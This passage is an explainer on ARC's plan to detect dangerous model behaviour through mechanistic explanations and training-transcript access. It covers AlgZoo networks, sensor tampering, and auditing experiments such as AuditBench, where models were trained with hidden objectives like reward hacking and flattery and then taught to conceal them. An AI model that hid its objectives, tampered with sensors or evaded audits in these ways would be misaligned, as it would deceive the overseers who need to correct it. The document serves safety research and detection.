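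On the experimental side, ARC has set the challenge of estimating the 432-weight network's accuracy from its structure at least as efficiently as sampling does. To rule out a lucky guess, the method has to succeed on average over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough, even for a network this small.

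## Are explanations as easy to find as the networks they explain?

ARC has not yet explained a network with 432 weights, but its plan requires explaining the largest models at a price developers can afford. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano described the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, the informal idea behind the no-coincidence conjecture. The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent finds a neural network's behaviour, so the second bet implies that a similar process could find the explanation with similar effort.

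### The two bets and their odds

Christiano uses "phenomenon" to mean a surprising result of a computational experiment. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table when we expected them to spread out evenly, or a simple search method might solve 99% of random logic puzzles when we expected 1%. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment.

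Machine learning is the exception. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 random maths problems and see that it solves most of them, but nobody can calculate its success rate from its weights. Christiano thinks networks differ from other computational systems only in being more complex, and he considers the first bet very likely to succeed.

Christiano's case for the second bet also comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, and Christiano hopes it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. He gives this less than even odds.

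The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because mathematicians choose what to study and probably prefer questions they have some hope of answering. A mathematician who discovers a pattern also usually had a reason to look for it, which is a start on explaining it, whereas gradient descent doesn't record why a change to the weights helped. If secure obfuscation exists, the second bet can't hold for every program, because nobody could efficiently recover an explanation of the obfuscated Searcher. The bet has to depend on something particular to the networks that training finds.

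In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals at about 10%. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's bets are going to fail, he sees a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. These figures are Christiano's own guesses about a project he runs.

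### AlgZoo

ARC can test the second bet with few resources on very small networks. ARC's AlgZoo collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, in four families that each learned a different simple task. An explanation of one of these networks has to provide an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights.

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second largest number in a list. The networks read the list one number at a time and then give each position a score. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. For a list of n numbers, a network with d hidden neurons has d weights for the incoming number, d² for the previous hidden state and nd for the scores.

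The smallest network that ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has 10 weights. ARC also built an ideal version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). Since ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀) = x₀, after the second number they hold

ReLU(x₁ − ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(−x₀)) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

ReLU(−x₁ + ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀)) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

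The first position's score is the first of these minus the second, or x₁ − x₀, and the second position's score is x₀ − x₁. For the list 3, 5, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that change from one region of inputs to another. In the regions that matter for accuracy, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,000, so the network makes mistakes only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. ARC calculates from this an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

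ARC also applied surprise accounting to this network. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4, and finding them almost equal in two more regions adds about 22, for a total of about 40 bits. By ARC's standard, a network is fully understood when this total is no more than the amount of optimization that went into selecting the network. ARC thinks this network plausibly meets that standard.

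Checking the regions one by one soon becomes impractical. The next network ARC studied has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling. But in the 432-weight network, each of the 16 neurons can be on or off at each of ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Most of these may never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

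ARC's explanation of this network covers only five neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built version. It also described the neurons only approximately and did not track the errors, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it does not include an estimate of the network's accuracy.

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a commenter claims to have solved this problem with a tool that calculates the network's accuracy from its weights. The tool's figure, 0.953019, matches the simulated figure to all six digits. The code is private, an AI model wrote the public summary, and nobody appears to have checked the claim independently. The perfect match is a reason for doubt, because a simulation with a million samples would typically be off by about 0.0002, and a reliable match to six digits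 would take more than 100 billion samples. The tool may have sorted the mistakes that appeared in the simulation into categories, in which case the totals would agree automatically.

Other readers have posted partial accounts of the network, including one in which a simple formula closely fits the activations of four neurons. To meet ARC's standard, these readers would have to derive such patterns from the weights and use them to estimate the network's accuracy.

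So far, this is evidence against the second bet. A network this small is easy to train, yet several researchers have failed to explain it. But they worked mostly by hand, while the bet is about automatic search. ARC describes the manual analysis as a warm-up, and Christiano says in the discussion that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. If automatic methods also fail on AlgZoo, it will be hard to believe they could work on a language model.

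### Deciding what to explain

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. He recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that outsiders would usually ask within minutes what it meant for an argument to explain a behaviour, or even what kind of mathematical object an argument was, and that he couldn't answer. ARC recommends his longer 2025 critique to readers who want to understand the objections to its work.

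The main problem he raises is *capacity allocation*, or how a process with limited computing power should choose what to explain. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in the history of the world rather than in the network, so the explanation has to take this pattern as given. But a process that can accept facts without explaining them might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and so miss a model that behaves well only to avoid correction.

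A process for finding explanations also fails if it explains too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A process rewarded for deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. To avoid this, it would have to explain only what the model has learned. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define this limit, and points out that it makes little sense to ask what a tiny network for finding the second largest number "understands".

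ARC considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the effort. Researchers could treat the model and detector as one network, try to explain why the detector so rarely fires, and trace the explanation back to the relevant parts of the model. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no actual plan for the tracing.

A commenter replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. Developers don't specify which facts a language model should memorize and which it should derive from something more general, but training settles this by reducing the loss. Perhaps a good loss function for explanations would do the same. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find what improves performance. Explaining a network also requires accounting for scheming, which may not affect performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it. This seems to me a sound objection to any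 score based on training performance alone.

Christiano gave a different answer in 2026, after he returned to ARC. When Matolcsi worked there, ARC expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen's value in chess. Christiano now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess network playing a known opponent. One explanation, about as long as the network's weights, should capture all the structure that training produced. Many unstructured details would remain, but the estimator would compute them on request, more precisely if given more time. Finding an explanation would therefore not require choosing which parts of the computation matter.

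To choose which facts about the outside world an explanation can use, Christiano proposes learning whatever facts are needed to predict the model's loss, with a preference for simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. A process that prefers simple facts should therefore derive the model's good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's own computation. ARC has not tested this because ARC would first need to explain networks in purely computational settings.

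This answer makes the plan clearer and easier to refute, but also more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges. ARC no longer has to decide which structure in a network is important, but it has to find all of it, which it can't yet do for a network with 432 weights. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it, so the exchange did not settle their disagreement.

Matolcsi also worries about explanations that rely on an agent's goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, even if we know nothing about how they do it. In the example of the diamond in the vault, a similar explanation would be that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. This explanation holds whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the images, so we can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

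### When two mechanisms pass the same test

Even a precise explanation can cover two different mechanisms. For example, primes pass Fermat's test, but so does the composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, because r⁵⁶¹ leaves remainder r when divided by 561 for every r below 561.

To see why, suppose first that none of the three primes divides r. Fermat proved that r^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by a prime p that does not divide r. So r² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, as do r¹⁰ when divided by 11 and r¹⁶ when divided by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, r⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 in all three cases. Multiplying by r shows that r⁵⁶¹ and r have the same remainder for each prime. If one of the primes does divide r, both remainders for that prime are 0, so they still match. Therefore r⁵⁶¹ − r is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of their product, 561.

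Primes and numbers like 561 pass the test for formally the same reason, which is that p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p of n. This is trivially true of a prime, because its only prime factor is itself, but for 561 it requires three coincidences. (The number must also have no repeated prime factors, a condition ARC leaves out. For example, 9 meets the stated condition but fails the test when r = 3.) An anomaly detector that relied on this shared explanation would not flag 561.

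Such exceptions are rare among random numbers, but a search can select for them. Suppose we ask an AI for a number above 3 that passes for every r and whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. Every such number is divisible by 3, so none is prime, and the smallest is 561. ARC fears a similar problem if an AI searches for actions that a predictor expects to produce good sensor readings. If tampering with the sensors is easier than doing the task, the search may find a way to tamper.

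The Miller–Rabin test is better in this case because it repeatedly halves the exponent and checks the remainder each time. With r = 2, dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1, so 561 must be composite.

The better test resembles Fermat's, but ARC sees no obvious way to derive one from the other automatically. It is also more complex, so it might be much harder to learn. ARC would like to specify the better test with fewer extra parameters than Fermat's test itself needs, for instance by pointing to parts of it and saying "randomize these". Mathematicians found a reliable, efficient alternative to Fermat's test only in the 1970s. This is a problem for the second bet, because a mechanism may be much easier to find than a way to tell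 when it is working as intended.

ARC's 20% guess about telling mechanisms apart predates the two bets. It was about whether a formal principle is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. The second bet is on a different claim, so the two estimates don't conflict.

If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, other approaches to alignment face the same obstacle. Developers couldn't train a model to report tampering honestly, because gradient descent can't learn a distinction that no efficient procedure can make. Interpretability wouldn't help either, however well researchers understood the model in other respects. In debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, the debaters might rely on the same kind of predictor and be unable to recognise tampering themselves. ARC notes that debate might then produce less capable systems rather than dangerous ones,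 though developers who used it would struggle to compete.

One alternative is to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task. Developers could install many redundant sensors, have other AI systems look for weaknesses, and reject any plan that might involve tampering. ARC thinks this could work for some time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems. But the most capable systems might still favour tampering, in which case only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them.

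## Does access to the training process make detection easier?

ARC wants to explain a network by following its training run and extending the explanation each time training adds structure to the weights. Most of the impossibility results don't cover this plan, because they concern a detector that receives only the finished network. A developer usually has much more, including the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

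### Levels of access

| What the investigator has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Running, reading and editing the finished network |
| Final weights and an earlier checkpoint | Seeing what the later part of training changed |
| Final weights and the training data | Seeing what training rewarded, and what never came up |
| Training transcript | Following every update from the initial weights onward |

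A checkpoint and the training data provide different information, and the transcript contains both. An investigator can always ignore extra information, so in principle more access never makes detection harder. For a feedforward network, an investigator with the final weights and enough computing time can already answer any exactly defined question about what the network computes and how, so access to training can only save time, though it may save an enormous amount.

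In the extreme case of the obfuscated Searcher, nobody can efficiently recover the original from the final weights. But a checkpoint from just before the obfuscation is the readable Searcher, and the transcript also records the obfuscator's random choices.

In June 2026 ARC gave obfuscation as a reason for watching training, because it believes a detector can't otherwise withstand an adversary. For example, a model might learn that some chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, when nobody else knows this. If the fact is added to the explanation of the model when the model learns it, an estimate of the risk of catastrophe can account for a plan that exploits it. ARC thinks extracting all such facts from the finished model would be completely infeasible. It accepts that its approach is, very loosely, like training a second model that is known to be honest.

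### Explaining one step at a time

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that the search for an explanation could keep pace with training. Suppose training is a local search that tries random small changes to the weights until one reduces the loss. If each change takes 20 bits to specify, training tries about a million candidates per step. If the matching update to the explanation also takes at most 20 bits, a second blind search can find it in about a million tries, or about a billion tries over 1,000 steps. Someone who starts from the finished network may have to find all 1,000 updates at once. Together these take up to 20,000 bits to specify, which allows about 10⁶⁰²⁰ possibilities, though a cleverer method might not need to try them blindly.

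The argument assumes a formal way to score explanations, which ARC was still trying to develop. It also assumes that the explanation never needs a larger update than the model does, and ARC gives a counterexample. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A correlation between cells may exist only because of a pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules. But such a pattern can cause a strong correlation only if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses as much computing time as the simulation should also find it.

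ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. It called this plausible and had found no clear counterexample. But gradient descent is harder to analyze than local search, because each step changes nearly all the weights slightly, and it isn't obvious which part of the explanation should change in response.

### The "train and explain" principle

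The matching sampling principle only requires that a good explanation exists. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm has to produce the explanation. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed supplies the random initial weights and the random choices of training data. For every architecture M, there should be an estimator G such that every T has an explaining algorithm A. From the same seed, A produces an explanation A(s) in at most a constant times T's running time. For every ε > 0, G must be mechanistic, take at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfy

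E_c,s[(G(T(s), A(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_T(s)(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c,s[Var_x[M_T(s)(c, x)]].

This is the earlier accuracy condition, except that the error is now averaged over seeds as well as over c. Giving A the seed is equivalent to giving it a full transcript of training, because A can run T on the seed and reproduce every step.

An average over seeds also limits the error of a single run, which matters because a developer usually trains a large model only once. The chance that a run's squared error is more than 100 times the average can't exceed 1%. If A takes as long as T, running it roughly doubles the computing needed. ARC considers that increase well worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, and it is far less than the 100- to 1,000-fold increase that weight-sparse models require. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes a more ambitious hope, that the extra computing would be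 a manageably small percentage of the computing used for training.

The principle is weak because it guarantees that each training algorithm T has some explaining algorithm A, but not that anyone can find A. Suppose T only copies out an obfuscated Searcher stored in its own code, so that its transcript contains no more information than the finished network. If an explanation exists, a suitable A also exists, because A could have the explanation stored in its code. But nobody who sees only T could efficiently write that A. To be useful to developers, a single explaining algorithm would have to work for gradient descent on whatever data they use.

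ARC's most concrete attempt concerns the wide network with a trained second layer. The task is to compute the explanation's tables of polynomial coefficients from the transcript in time proportional to the transcript's length. ARC believes it can build the tables alongside training. It is easy to see why this might work. Before the final activation function, the output is

v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + …,

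where φ is the activation function, the wᵢ are the fixed first-layer weights and the vᵢ are the trained ones. Each polynomial coefficient is therefore a sum of terms vᵢkᵢ, where kᵢ depends only on wᵢ. If a training step raises vᵢ by 0.01, the coefficient rises by 0.01kᵢ, so an algorithm that follows training can keep a running total.

However, applying the same formula to the final values of vᵢ gives the same total. Using the transcript spreads the computation across training but provides no information that is hard to extract from the finished weights. Training both layers would be a better test because the kᵢ would change too, but ARC lists that only as a direction for later work.

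In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano added that an explanation built during training should answer typical questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. Safety questions are often specific, and someone would have to find that extra advice after training.

### An unlucky seed

Someone who observes training sometimes knows a fact about the network that has no structural explanation. For example, ARC describes a training algorithm that tries many random candidates and keeps one whose average output happens to be extreme.

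For example, suppose there are 2²⁰ candidate networks, about a million, each completely specified by 20 bits. They have no structure, so each returns 0 or 1 like a coin toss on each of 1,024 possible inputs. A candidate's average output has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points. Training runs every candidate on every input and keeps the one with the highest average. With a million candidates, that average should be about 4.9 standard deviations above 50%, or roughly 57.6%.

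Anyone who watched this search can predict the winner's average without running it. An investigator who has only the final weights and time for 100 runs can estimate the average by sampling, with a typical error of about 5 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to assume that the other 924 inputs resemble the ones it has tried, and no structure suggests that they do. It therefore estimates 50% for those inputs and ends up about 7 points too low, which is worse than sampling. If the explanation includes that training kept the highest of a million candidates, the estimator can correct for this underestimate.

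The estimator has to use that fact without verifying it. Nothing about the network's structure supports it, so the only ways to check it are to try the remaining inputs or repeat the whole selection. ARC accepts this because the principle guarantees accuracy on average over seeds, even if individual explanations can't be verified. If explanations had to be verifiable, ARC would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the length of the weights. In this example the factor is 20, which allows 2,000 runs, more than enough to try all 1,024 inputs. For a network with a trillion weights the factor would be at least a trillion, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical.

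The example also shows that an accurate transcript can mislead. If a developer trains 1,000 networks and releases one, a perfect transcript of that run omits the other 999, and an investigator would treat an extreme network as a typical one. Keeping only the networks that pass a safety test is the same kind of selection, so the record needs to include the networks that failed.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

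Anthropic tested the value of access in a 2025 auditing game. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour), and to conceal it. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. This is encouraging about auditing, but with only one team lacking the weights and data, the effect of access can't be separated from that of skill. Because the other teams had both, the comparison also can't show which of the two helped.

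Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained versions of one 70-billion-weight model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a lighter or a heavier method, which produced 56 models.

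The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. The average success rates for some of these tools were:

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
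| Model writes the user's messages, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

Access to the weights did not reliably help. Tools that used the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the lighter concealment training. They made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points after the heavier concealment training.

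The most successful tools seem to work by recovering traces of the training data. For example, one behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which the agent rarely discovered by chatting. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training data contained such users. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with lighter concealment training. Having the model continue raw text worked 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the lighter concealment training.

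The agent never saw the training data, and access to it would have made most of these audits trivial. For each behaviour, models were trained on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents that described it. An investigator could usually have identified the behaviour by reading a few dozen of these. This suggests that data access is very effective against deliberate training, but it is weak evidence about targets that nobody put into the data on purpose.

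Even knowing how a developer trained a model would help an auditor choose tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest.

The results also show that extra access can hurt in practice, because agents often relied on misleading evidence that an ideal investigator would discount. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own, and often pursued wrong ideas from the summaries. Models whose activations were shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

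### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The same experiment provides indirect evidence that checkpoints help detection. After the first stage of training, which planted the behaviours, the models often readily disclosed them when asked. The models concealed them only after the second stage, so an auditor with a checkpoint from between the two stages could have discovered many of the behaviours just by asking. This depends on the order of training, because a network that acquired a target and a reason to hide it at the same time would leave no such checkpoint.

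Comparing the model with the original can also narrow the search. The first stage could change each weight matrix it adapted only by adding the product of two thin matrices, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows. For an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix, about a million numbers determine this change, compared with 64 million entries in the full matrix.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues that compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. An AI agent that saw the differences inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their own models easier to audit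 than models whose bad behaviour emerges diffusely. Comparing versions of a model is therefore probably most useful when a short, specialised stage of training caused the problem.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced another approach, *introspection adapters*, on its *Alignment Science Blog*. This approach trains a language model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. If the model might be deceptive, an investigator would still want independent evidence that its reports were true.

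Checkpoints can also serve as a control when researchers look for a particular algorithm, since the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested could "find" one even in random weights. Training probably contributed something if the algorithm becomes easier to find over successive checkpoints. An algorithm that is just as easy to find in the initial weights probably comes from the method used to find it.

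### Where the training record falls short

If the training algorithm can be any program, the earlier impossibility results apply again. For example, a training program could take a whole number n as its seed, run a program M on an input w for n steps, and output the Searcher if M has stopped and the Table if it hasn't. No general procedure can decide whether such a program ever outputs the Searcher, although the investigator can inspect the output of any single run.

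Knowing that a network was trained by gradient descent does not sufficiently limit what the training could have done. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent can carry out any efficient learning algorithm if someone designs the network and its starting weights for the purpose. The investigator therefore also needs to know that training began from ordinary random weights, which requires a record going back to the start of training.

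That could be a serious practical problem. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them further for particular uses. Matolcsi imagines ARC arriving at a company that now only refines a base model it trained years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model. Even if ARC were present from the start, it would have to explain why the model predicts text well, and the explanation would have to be general enough to adapt later to any specific behaviour. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since learning to predict text also builds general abilities that later training can redirect, but he finds the task daunting.

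Transcripts are also vast. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, so copies from 100,000 steps would take up 200 petabytes. An explaining algorithm that works during training can discard each copy after use. If the algorithm runs later, the developer can keep only the code, data and seed, and recompute the rest. ARC discusses an extreme case, the game-playing network AlphaZero, which had no training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a seed are enough in principle to reproduce it, but only by repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs that produce the network, each longer than the last but faster to run.

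An outside investigator also has to trust the record, which a dishonest developer could falsify. The investigator could check it by repeating parts of the run. Suppose checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 equal segments, and the investigator reruns 50 at random to see whether each leads to the next checkpoint. This takes 5% of the original computing. It would almost certainly expose a developer who had falsified 100 segments, but it has only a 5% chance of catching a single falsified segment, which is enough to substitute different weights. Rerunning every segment would catch it, but would take as much computing as the original run and still wouldn't reveal other runs that the developer had discarded.

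Finally, a complete and accurate record of what training rewarded doesn't show what the network learned to pursue. In the mazes with red doors, for example, both possible targets earned the same rewards. The difference may show up in the weights, but finding it there still requires interpreting them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a harder case, in which a capable model drifts towards ambitious long-term goals during training. Such a model would behave well in evaluations, so training would reinforce the change and the recorded scores wouldn't show it.

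The training data can at least show which targets the rewards failed to distinguish. For example, if every door in the training mazes was red, an investigator would know to test the network in a maze with a blue door to see whether it seeks doors or red things.
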